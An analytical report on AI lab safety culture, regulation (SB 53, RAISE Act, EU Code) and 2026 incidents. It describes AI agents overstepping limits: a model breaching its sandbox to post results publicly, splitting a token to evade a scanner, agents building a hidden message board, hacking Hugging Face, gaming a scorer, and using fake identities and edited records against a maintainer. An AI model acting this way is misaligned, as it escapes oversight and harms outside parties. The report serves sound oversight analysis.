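Rivals can copy a safety practice, and lawmakers can require it, only after someone has written it down. But a training run can produce something new that no policy or statute covers, leaving staff a day or two to decide how to react. People who argue that one lab's safety culture matters base much of their case on such decisions, because neither a competitor nor a government can make them for the lab.

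### Why rules run out

Economists call a contract incomplete when it doesn't specify what the parties must do in every situation that could arise. Suppose a homeowner hires a builder to fit a kitchen, under a contract that fixes the price, the materials and the finishing date. The builder takes down the old cupboards and finds damp in the wall. The contract doesn't mention damp, because nobody knew about it. The owner is on a flight until evening, and the fitters are due in an hour. Once the new cupboards are up, she won't be able to check what he did about the damp. He can stop and deal with it at his own expense, or cover it and finish on time.

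The contract fails here because the people who wrote it could not foresee the case, the owner cannot observe the relevant fact, and she cannot act in time. Broader wording, such as "repair any defect", would help with the first problem, but somebody would still have to judge what counts as a defect. An inspector would help with the second, if he came before the cupboards went up.

The economist Oliver Hart argued that whoever controls an asset decides everything the contract leaves open. The developer of a frontier model controls its weights, the computers it runs on and the logs of the model's activity.

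### What three sets of rules leave to the developer

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, after the governor had vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). Most of its duties, set out in the online archive AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), fall on companies that earn over $500 million a year and train models with more than 10^26 operations. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that New York's governor signed a first version of the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended one in March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, closely follows California's law and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI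 Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act.

| Question | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| When is a model dangerous? | The developer defines its own thresholds, § 22757.12(a)(2) | The same, § 1421(1)(b) | The developer defines measurable tiers, including at least one its model hasn't reached, Measure 4.1 |
| How much risk is acceptable? | The developer reviews whether its safeguards are adequate, § 22757.12(a)(4) | The same, § 1421(1)(d) | The developer writes and justifies the criteria and adds an "appropriate" safety margin, Measure 4.1 |
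| Which tests must it run? | Its own, with a published summary of the results, § 22757.12(c)(2) | The same, § 1421(3)(b) | At least state-of-the-art tests, some of them open-ended, Measure 3.2 |
| What about models used inside the company? | The developer describes how it manages the risk, § 22757.12(a)(10) | The same, § 1421(1)(j) | The developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, Measure 1.2 |

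An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53's approach "very light-touch". The law's main force comes from § 22757.15, under which a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it breaks its own framework. This turns voluntary promises into legal duties, but a company can change a promise if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days (§ 22757.12(b)(2)). New York's maximum penalty rises to $3 million for repeat violations. These sums are small for the largest labs. Anthropic's contract with SpaceX alone will cost it $1 million about every 14 minutes at full capacity.

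The European Code is stricter. Under Measure 4.2, a signatory may proceed with a model only if it has found the risk acceptable. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, points out that companies must set their criteria beforehand, so they can't relax them when a launch is near. This is a real constraint, but signatories may update their frameworks if they log the changes (Measure 1.3). They may also express a risk as a word such as "moderate" instead of a number (Measure 3.4), so two honest teams could disagree about whether the same model's risk is acceptable.

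The Code's standard for tests also changes with the industry. If a careful lab invents a better test and it becomes the state of the art, every signatory has to match it, without any action by lawmakers. One lab's culture could influence its rivals this way even if their managers don't want to copy it.

Lawmakers did not expect their rules alone to ensure safety. California's legislature wrote that "collective safety will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", and New York's repeated the sentence. The European drafters went further and added Measure 8.3 to promote "a healthy risk culture".

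### Six decisions in the life of a model

Developers first have to decide what to reward in reinforcement learning. The reward for an answer combines several signals, such as whether the answer is correct, safe and liked by users. None of the three sets of rules specifies how much weight each signal should get. A lawmaker could hardly choose the weights, because a signal that improves one combination can make another worse.

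Developers must also decide how hard to look for a dangerous capability. Suppose a model can complete a dangerous task in one attempt out of fifty. A team that tries ten times has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no success, while a team that tries a hundred times has a 13 per cent chance. Both teams can truthfully report that they tested for the capability. The Code's safety margin is supposed to allow for capabilities that tests miss, but the developer decides its size. More testing takes time, and a dangerous result may delay the release further, so a team in a hurry has two reasons to test less.

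Results are often ambiguous. Williams and Freund explain that version 3 of Anthropic's policy sets the threshold for automated research at a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one. No instrument measures that directly, and METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up covered a wide range. Somebody at the company has to decide whether such an estimate means that the threshold has been crossed and the safeguards attached to it are required.

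A training run may also start to behave oddly between two scheduled tests. Most oddities are harmless bugs, and stopping a large run wastes expensive computing time. If one oddity in fifty is a sign of danger, an engineer who stops the run every time will raise 49 false alarms for each real one. Whether she keeps stopping it will depend largely on how her managers treat her after the false alarms. A law can require the company to have a procedure for stopping a run, but it can't make her colleagues patient with false alarms.

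Once the model works, the lab decides who may use it internally. SB 53 counts a model as deployed only when a third party can use it (§ 22757.11(e)), so a developer doesn't have to publish a transparency report while it keeps the model in-house. The developer's framework has to cover the decision to use a model "extensively internally", but the statute doesn't define "extensively", so a lab could dispute whether use by fifty researchers qualifies. California receives confidential summaries of the lab's internal-use assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer specifies. In New York, the regulator has to agree to the schedule. The leading model usually changes in less than three months, so even quarterly summaries are slow for this field.

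Finally, if something goes wrong, the lab has to decide whether to tell anyone. Both state laws require reports of "critical safety incidents", most of which involve death, injury or a catastrophe that has already happened. If nobody has come to harm, the developer must report only if a model used deception against it to get round its controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". A catastrophe here means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. California allows 15 days from the discovery of an incident. New York will allow 72 hours, and this period can also start when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so a company can't gain time by delaying a formal finding. In both states, an imminent risk of death or serious injury shortens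 the deadline to 24 hours.

### The update that felt slightly off

Several of these decisions went wrong at once when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025, against the instincts of some of its testers. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which is frank about the mistake but comes from the company that made it.

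OpenAI added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes that each looked beneficial alone. Together, these changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept the model from flattering people. The updated model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear, although OpenAI's staff had discussed that risk for some time and the company's published principles for its models discouraged it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy. OpenAI released the update anyway because users had responded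 well.

A rule requiring a test for sycophancy would probably have produced the right decision, and anyone could write one now. In early 2025, an outside lawmaker would have had to think of it before the company added such a test to its own release process. SB 53 would not have helped even if it had been in force, because it addresses harms on the scale of 50 deaths in a single incident, far more severe than flattery. The European Code requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, but OpenAI had done that kind of testing and gave too little weight to what the testers noticed.

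A rule that let any tester block a release would have stopped this update, along with many good ones. If each of ten testers independently has a one-in-ten chance of feeling uneasy about a harmless update, 65 per cent of harmless updates will face at least one objection. Managers would soon appoint fewer testers, or testers would learn to keep their doubts to themselves.

A more promising rule would require the company to investigate whenever testers' impressions conflict with measurements. OpenAI adopted something similar, promising to treat problems with deception, reliability or a model's personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence rests on impressions and the user trials look good. It also planned to add tests for sycophancy, try some updates on volunteers first and give hands-on testing more weight. But these changes don't specify how strong an impression must be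 to block a launch, so managers will still have to judge that themselves.

The correction also happened too quickly for any regulator to have directed it. OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday, changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the old version on Monday. A report due in 15 days would have arrived after the correction was complete.

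### The model that would not stop at its limits

The second case is more favourable to rules. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an unreleased model that could work for very long periods without supervision and had recently disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. Earlier models gave up and returned to the user when they reached the limits of their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, but this one often kept trying.

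In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. Its instructions were to post the results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the public benchmark's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then posted its results on GitHub. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries cited it. One of them came from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which another company was testing on the same benchmark.

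In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked it after detecting an access token, a kind of digital key. The model split the token in two, disguised the pieces and reassembled them while the program was running, so the scanner never detected the whole token. It stated that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

After incidents like these, OpenAI paused internal use of the model. A rule such as "suspend any model that breaks out of its sandbox" would have led to the same decision. A lawmaker could have written it years earlier, because people have long worried about AI systems escaping control. But the rule would have worked only if somebody inside the company had noticed the escape and admitted to it. Outsiders looking at the submission on GitHub could not see that the model had been told to keep its results internal.

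The token would have been harder to catch with a rule. OpenAI's controls checked one action at a time, and each step could look acceptable even when the whole sequence was not. OpenAI learned from the incidents that it had to monitor the whole sequence. A rule requiring companies to block forbidden actions would have left the same gap.

SB 53 was in force by then, but it is doubtful that the statute required a report. Disguising a token to get past a scanner looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's controls. But the model announced what it was doing, and a lawyer could reasonably argue that copying other systems' solutions doesn't show a materially increased risk of catastrophe. OpenAI had to decide whether its own incident qualified, and the public can't check that decision because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law (§ 22757.13(f)).

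No rule settled when the model could go back online. OpenAI built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer and added a monitor that could pause a session. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad behaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be low severity. In one of the missed cases, the model tried to log in to other employees' computing sessions without a good reason. In another, it issued a command to shut down every process it had permission to stop, which failed only because it timed out. A stricter reviewer might have called the second case a near miss and kept the model offline.

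OpenAI restored limited access to the model several weeks before it told the public, and reported that this one model had shown no serious evasion since. In the same month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the company did not take the same care with everything it was running.

### Can rules govern the process instead?

Supporters of regulation can accept that no lawmaker could have predicted either case but still argue that rules don't need to dictate the decision if they control how the company makes it. For example, Measure 8.1 of the European Code requires companies to name the people responsible at every level of the organisation, according to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk.

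One way to do this is to require a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Measure 7.2 of the Code comes close. Before releasing a model, a signatory must explain in detail to the EU's AI Office why it considers the risk acceptable, under what foreseeable conditions that justification would fail, and how it decided to proceed. Writing this down makes a weak point harder to ignore. But a safety case for the GPT-4o update would have looked strong, with good test scores and satisfied users. Its writers might have given the testers' unease one sentence, if they had thought it worth including.

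Somebody also has to judge the argument. In a statement published in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the Code's chairs wrote that the AI Office's staff were excellent but few, and so busy with urgent deadlines that nobody had the job of watching frontier developments. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. A regulator with enough experts could make some of these judgements, but it would still depend on the company for most of its evidence.

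Protected reporting is meant to bring that evidence out. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees who warn the authorities or a manager about a "specific and substantial danger" from a catastrophic risk, or about a breach of the statute (Labor Code § 1107.1). Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and normally share the reports with their directors every quarter. The main protection covers only staff responsible for addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, though others keep their existing right to report violations of the law. A tester who thinks a chatbot feels slightly off has neither a specific danger nor a violation to report. At OpenAI in April 2025, the testers did speak up, but no manager would delay the launch because of what they said.

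Outside evaluators can see facts that a regulator can't. Measure 3.5 of the European Code requires signatories to give independent evaluators free access to a released model, unless the model is no riskier than one already shown to be safe. It also normally bars signatories from delaying publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. This access comes too late to inform the decision to launch. Evaluators who work inside a lab could see the evidence earlier, within the limits they have negotiated with the lab. They could have asked OpenAI why it was overruling its testers. But unless they also had the power to stop a launch, the company could have answered and launched anyway.

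Anthropic's policy requires an independent review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the company has significantly redacted it. A highly capable model would have to automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields that could upset international security or the balance of power. Williams and Freund conclude that in all other cases Anthropic will be "grading its own homework". Mowshowitz doubts that a law could make such reports hard to game, and writes that outsiders can do no more than notice when a company ignores the spirit of the exercise.

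Courts can also fill gaps that lawmakers missed. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care, a standard that a judge can apply to a case nobody predicted. But a court needs the company's records, and it usually acts years after the harm. No award of damages could make up for a large enough catastrophe. Mowshowitz considers liability vital but says it isn't enough on its own, because the incentives are misaligned.

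These measures would still improve many decisions. If OpenAI had been required to record why it was overruling its testers and show that record to an evaluator, someone might have asked for another week. But people inside the lab would choose what to record and how hard to look for problems, and would usually be the first to know that something was wrong.

Sceptics can point out that even at a careful lab, the decisions outsiders can't see are the ones in which a manager under pressure can most easily save time. A lab that tests a model on a dangerous task ten times instead of a hundred may gain a few days on its rivals, and its published summary may look just as reassuring. If competition weakens a lab's safety culture, it may do so in these decisions first, long before the lab breaks a written promise.

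## Do labs with different safety practices produce measurably safer or riskier models?

Outsiders rarely learn how many times a lab repeated a test or how it treated engineers who had concerns, but they can examine its models. If safety culture matters, a careful lab's models should do less harm than a less careful lab's. Testing this requires measuring how carefully each lab works and how risky its models are, and comparing models of similar capability.

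Counting how often each lab's models escape their test environments can mislead when the models differ in capability. Suppose a careful lab's highly capable model tries to escape in 5 per cent of runs and succeeds in 80 per cent of those attempts, while a careless lab's weaker model tries in 20 per cent of runs and succeeds in 10 per cent of them. The careful lab's model then escapes in 4 per cent of all runs and the careless lab's in 2 per cent, which makes the careful lab look twice as dangerous. Once the careless lab's models become as capable, they will escape in 16 per cent of runs if they still try as often.

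### Grades for nine companies

The broadest measure of practice is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts, including the computer scientists Stuart Russell and David Krueger, graded nine companies in six areas covering 37 indicators. They used public documents, benchmark results and the companies' survey answers, and decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. The published scores are averages of their grades. This table reproduces the institute's scorecard, except the governance area.

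| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D |
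| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | D- |

Small gaps in these scores mean little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C with a score of 2.28, and a 2.3 would have kept it at C+. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell how much they disagreed. The gap between the top three companies and the bottom three is much harder to dismiss.

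Most of a lab's grade in the AI Safety Index depends on documents, governance and disclosure, not on how its models behave. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) notes that the scores are not certifications of how safely any particular model performs in use. The current harms category comes closest to measuring that, and its results are only loosely linked to labs' safety practices. Z.ai (Zhipu) and Alibaba have no published safety framework and got an F for risk assessment, but both did better on current harms than Meta, which has a framework. The index's experts thought the two Chinese companies' ratings largely reflected China's regulations, not their own leadership on safety. They also credited Meta, which rose from sixth place to fourth, with a more detailed framework, but adding detail to a framework doesn't by itself change how a model behaves.

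Low grades may partly reflect companies' failure to answer the survey. xAI, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Mistral did not respond, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. Mistral objected that the index doesn't suit its approach of building models that anyone can download and modify. High grades are also imperfect evidence, because a company can earn some of them by publishing good policies. At Meta, for example, the experts found a reasonable whistleblowing policy but also a non-disparagement agreement that the company actively enforces.

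### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other

Testing models directly avoids relying on what companies say about their policies. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's public models and published the results in August. OpenAI (2025) covers Anthropic's Claude models, and *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) covers OpenAI's. Both reports compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The companies relaxed some of their filters so that the tests would show how the models themselves behaved.

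| Behaviour | Tester | Better results | Worse results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping to the developer's instructions when a user pushes against them | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | OpenAI's models, with o3 close behind |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts designed to get round a model's training | OpenAI | o3, o4-mini | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 |
| Avoiding false answers about real people, without web search | OpenAI | Opus 4, Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o | o3, o4-mini |
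| Scheming against the people in charge | OpenAI | o3, Sonnet 4 | Opus 4 with reasoning switched on, o4-mini |
| Refusing to help simulated users do harm | Anthropic | o3, Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 |
| Challenging a user's apparent delusions | Anthropic | o3 and others, though none was free of the fault | Opus 4, GPT-4.1 |
| Accepting harmless requests | Anthropic | Sonnet 4 | o3 |

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's models were safer overall, and some of the differences are hard to interpret. When OpenAI tested the models on hard factual questions without web search, the Claude models refused to answer as many as 70 per cent of them. OpenAI's models nearly always tried to answer, and gave more right answers but many more wrong ones. In one of the two factual tests, o3 and the two Claude models had about the same ratio of right answers to wrong ones.

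Suppose half of the answers each model attempts are right. Out of 100 questions, a model that refuses 70 gives 15 right answers and 15 wrong ones, while a model that never refuses gives 50 of each. The cautious model is safer for people who believe whatever they read, but people who check the answers will get more from the other one. The difference nearly disappears in ordinary use, because models answer such questions very well when they can search the web.

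In Anthropic's tests of extreme simulated scenarios, OpenAI's o3 refused harmless requests in about 4 per cent of conversations, against less than 1 per cent for Anthropic's Sonnet 4. Which lab's models seemed overcautious therefore depended on whether the tester asked for a biography or for help with computer security.

The widest gap was in misuse. Bowman and colleagues had a version of Claude play the user in about 1,000 conversations of 32 turns each and 250 longer ones. Claude Opus 4 scored the results, almost always with no indication of which model had produced them. When the developer's instructions encouraged compliance, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often gave detailed help with planning violence or buying illegal drugs, usually after a simple request. Opus 4 did many of the same things, but generally only after more persuasion. o3 and Sonnet 4 were much more careful.

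In April 2025, under the same competitive pressure, OpenAI released both GPT-4.1, one of the most permissive models in the comparison, and o3, one of the most cautious. OpenAI credits reasoning for o3's good results, which would make a training technique more important than culture. But reasoning didn't always help. o4-mini, also a reasoning model, did poorly on the scheming tests, and Opus 4 did worse on them with reasoning than without.

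Other research also found large differences within labs. Researchers from Anthropic's fellowship programme and the Thinking Machines Lab wrote over 300,000 scenarios that forced models to choose between competing principles. Models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI responded very differently to many of them, even when the models came from the same company. A good result for one model is therefore weak evidence about the next model from the same lab.

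Each company designed and marked its own tests, which could have favoured its own models, but Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic concluded that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini were as well aligned overall as Anthropic's models, or better. A few months after OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that flattered users, they also found that every model except o3, including Anthropic's own, struggled with sycophancy to some degree.

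A lab tests for the faults it already knows about, which can skew comparisons with other labs' models. OpenAI's testers had found the prompts for one test by searching for weaknesses in OpenAI's models, so a Claude model with different weaknesses would do well on it. OpenAI's automatic grader also made mistakes, most often by failing Claude for refusing indirectly. Both companies warned against precise comparisons, and all six models are now old, so the results can't rank the models of late 2026.

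### DeepSeek's missing tests and Grok's images

OpenAI and Anthropic are the two highest-rated companies in the index, so their exercise can't show what happens at labs with poor ratings. DeepSeek, one of those labs, released V3.2 in December 2025 without reporting any safety tests. This was bad practice, but it isn't evidence of how the model behaves. DeepSeek may have tested V3.2 and kept the results to itself, or it may not have tested it at all. A lab that publishes unflattering results can easily appear more dangerous than one that publishes nothing.

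In early 2026, people used xAI's Grok to turn ordinary photographs of real people into sexualised images without their consent. The link between safety practice and harm is much easier to see in this case. The abuse was predictable, and xAI could have discovered before release that Grok would make such images by asking it for one. The index's experts found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI.

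xAI's F for current harms fits this episode, but the experts assigned it months after the abuse, so it doesn't show that ratings predict harm. The previous edition of the index, from December 2025, is a better test. It ranked xAI fourth, ahead of Meta, just before the worst of the abuse.

### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, began with models that the public had never used. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the attack to May, when the company was training several research models that it didn't plan to release. OpenAI ran many copies of a model as agents on separate tasks. In many of these tasks, the agents had no internet access and no way to communicate.

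On 12 May, an agent left a note on an internal server that supplied software, asking other agents for a missing file. Two weeks later, an agent found a way to reach the internet through the same server. Other agents read the notes and added their own, using the server as a message board. An OpenAI team noticed some of the messages and the forbidden internet access in late May.

By 4 July the agents were using the server so heavily that it stopped working. OpenAI's security staff opened an investigation the next day, closed some of the holes and rebuilt the server, which erased the message board. The leaders of that response did not know the board existed or realise what communication between the agents meant. OpenAI then restarted its cybersecurity tests.

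One of these tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. OpenAI gave its agents a lot of time to reason, and they rarely gave up. By 8 July, some stuck agents had rebuilt the board and got back online. On 10 July, one of them found Hugging Face login details exposed on the internet and shared them. Over the next two days, the agents used unknown security flaws to break into Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems. Along the way, an agent broke into an application belonging to a customer of another company, Modal.

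*OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes what METR and Redwood Research found when OpenAI asked them to investigate. About 1,200 agents had sent some 70,000 messages on the board, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. They had already found a way to produce the test answers without solving the tasks, and were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could get it to accept those answers as genuine. The effort was pointless because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had got its answer.

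Some agents recognised that they were going too far. One wrote in its private reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized" and that it still had a goal to reach. Another hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until a third agent posted "GO" on the board with a six-minute deadline.

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether its own data was affected. An internal alert on 19 July led OpenAI to its own agents, which by then also had full control of one of its research clusters. On 20 July, a week after the worst of the attack, OpenAI connected the agents to it, and disclosed this publicly the next day. It later paused some of its training.

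The investigation shows fairly directly how a lab's practices can make a model more dangerous. In one training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly cheated by searching for hidden files and probing the limits of their environment, and the training process rewarded them for it. Staff had seen a warning sign, but the people who needed to know about it did not. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several such signs.

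No rival has published a comparable study of its own research systems, so this evidence doesn't prove that OpenAI was more careless than its rivals. The attack does count against the index as a predictor. The index used evidence up to 3 June and ranked OpenAI first in risk assessment because of its wide range of tests. The attack arose from one of those tests, which OpenAI was not monitoring closely enough. The model mainly responsible was for internal use only, so a comparison of public models would have missed it.

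### Four labs and one contractor

The other break-ins of 2026 come closer to a controlled comparison, because the same kind of setup error affected models from four labs. Irregular, a security-testing company, ran cybersecurity tests in which models attacked fictional companies. Some of its test machines were connected to the real internet by mistake, and models from all four labs got into real organisations' systems.

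| Lab | What its models did | How the public found out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three models entered the systems of three organisations | Anthropic disclosed it at the end of July |
| OpenAI | Broke into a real website with the same name as a fictional company | OpenAI disclosed it on 4 August |
| Meta | Compromised an outside company's systems | Meta confirmed it in early August |
| Google | Entered the systems of three companies in May | The Wall Street Journal reported it in September, and Google confirmed it |

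Irregular says the cases at all four labs were one issue and that it told the labs in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*). It has declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Some news reports also link Irregular to the attack on Hugging Face. But *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that OpenAI says its incident with Irregular was separate, and OpenAI's own account places the attack in its internal tests.

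These labs' overall grades ranged from C+ to D+, and models from all of them got into real systems. This is only weak evidence that safety practices make no difference, because nobody has published how many faulty tests each model took, so we can't compare rates. Anthropic's models had also been told that they had no internet access, which gave them a reason to treat what they found as part of the exercise.

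The models' next actions may be a better guide. Google says that Gemini stopped in all three cases once it detected that it had entered a real company, according to Antena 3's *Google spune că modelul său de inteligență artificială, Gemini, a spart securitatea*. If other labs' models carried on in the same situation, that would be an important difference. But this is Google's own account of a case it had not planned to make public, and checking it would require full records from all four labs.

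The labs differed in how open they were. Anthropic searched more than 141,000 test runs after OpenAI admitted to the Hugging Face attack, as BTW Media's *Anthropic says Claude models breached three organisations during cyber tests* reports. Google made sure the three companies heard about the break-ins but saw no need to tell the public, because the companies had suffered no damage.

A lab that searches harder or runs more tests will find more incidents. Three incidents in 141,000 runs is about one in 47,000, so a lab with equally risky models that ran only 1,000 such tests would have a 98 per cent chance of finding none. Labs that never hire an outside tester can't have this kind of incident, so the absence of DeepSeek and Mistral from the table isn't evidence that their models are safer.

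### The British institute's runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, produced the result that fits worst with Anthropic's reputation. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models in July 2026. In ten of those runs, AISI counted a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people or organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

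In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It used several invented identities to press a maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it publicly, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed.

Mythos 5 took such actions in nine of its 43 runs (21 per cent), while both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from one of its 35 runs (3 per cent). If the runs were independent, a difference this large would arise by chance only about one time in fifty. But the runs weren't independent, because most of the actions came from one agent's continuous activity, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left. The evidence against Mythos 5 is therefore weaker than its share of the actions, 17 of 19, suggests.

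The test settings also matter. AISI deliberately allowed internet access, switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks, and didn't tell the agents to leave outsiders alone. In some runs, faulty instructions made the task look impossible within its intended scope. But agents sometimes misbehaved even when they had everything they needed. Unlike OpenAI's agents in July, these agents didn't break out of their test environment. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence* warns against confusing an escape with misuse of access that the tester has granted.

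Two of the confounders are especially hard to remove. One is capability. A weaker model might never have thought of inventing several people, or might have done it too badly to be included in the report. The other five models took no unauthorised actions in their 44 runs, which may mean they were safer or just less capable.

A model may also behave differently if it thinks it is being tested. AISI can't yet say when the agent understood that its actions were real. An agent that believes everything is simulated may attack people it would otherwise leave alone. A model may also behave well because it recognises a test. Suppose one model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations but in 1 per cent of the tests it recognises, and it recognises four tests out of five. Testers will measure a rate of 2.8 per cent. A rival that misbehaves 5 per cent of the time everywhere will look worse, although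 it misbehaves half as often in real use.

AISI is independent of the labs, but it designed its runs to compare two versions of a test, not to compare labs. It discovered the misbehaviour only when its security staff noticed unusual network traffic. According to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026), Anthropic said it would conduct its own investigation of the incident and wanted to learn more from AISI.

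### Which differences survive

With so few labs, chance could easily produce a pattern. If we ranked four labs by their safety practices and by the safety of their models, and the two were unrelated, the rankings would still be identical one time in 24. Comparing nine labs would reduce this problem, but the index's three leaders also have some of the most capable models and the largest budgets, so we couldn't tell how much of even a strong pattern was due to culture.

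Of the differences between the labs, openness is least affected by these objections. Anthropic and OpenAI published findings that embarrassed them, while Google waited until a newspaper was involved. Disclosure after an incident doesn't make the model that caused it any safer, but it lets other people fix the same fault before it affects their own models.

Some differences in everyday harm also remain. Test settings and unequal disclosure don't easily explain the harm from Grok's images, because it happened to real people through the ordinary product. GPT-4.1 was also much more willing to help with misuse than Claude Sonnet 4, though OpenAI's own o3 was as careful as Sonnet 4, and filters outside the model may have blocked much of the harmful help in practice. In both cases the company could have reduced the harm with existing methods, so a lab that cared more about the problem could have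 done better.

Nobody has shown that labs with different safety practices produce models that differ in their risk of catastrophic harm. The unauthorised break-ins of 2026 involved models from the four highest-rated labs, and no company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which includes its plans for keeping control of much more capable AI. Records of past harm won't settle the question soon. If one lab has a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year and another has a 2 per cent chance, their chances of a clean record after ten years are about 90 and 82 per cent. Near misses are more common and would reveal a difference sooner, but only if every lab searched its records for them and published the number of runs as well as failures.

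## What do other hazardous industries show about a careful firm among careless rivals?

AI developers' accident records are still too short to settle much, but those of airlines, oil refineries, and nuclear and chemical plants go back decades. Those records can help show whether companies facing the same competition end up equally safe, and whether one company's high standards raise everyone else's.

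### Airlines with thin profits

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large US airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents in a given year with its operating margin (profit before interest and tax as a share of revenue) the year before. She adjusted for the number and length of flights and for changes that affected every airline, such as better aircraft.

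A profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher (one standard deviation) was associated with 7.4 per cent fewer accidents. At the accident rate of the early 1980s, that is a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures. This estimate is just short of statistical significance at the 5 per cent level. But the link was stronger and more precisely estimated when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years, so it is hard to attribute to some managers being good at both profit and safety.

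The same rise in margin was associated with roughly 15 to 20 per cent fewer accidents among the smallest airlines in the sample, but had no clear effect among the largest. Rose suggests that regulators may have watched the largest airlines more closely, which left the smaller ones freer to cut back on safety when money was short. Frontier labs have much more freedom over safety than any of these airlines did, so their precautions may depend even more on their finances.

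A later study of 133 US airlines from 1990 to 2007 complicates this. Brigham Young University reports that airlines were safest when their results were much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10 per cent that an airline's results differed from its profit goal, its chance of an accident was 7 per cent lower. Airlines close to their targets were the riskiest, perhaps because a small saving could decide whether they met them. In Dafoe's account of AI competition, the pressure is likewise strongest on labs that are nearly level.

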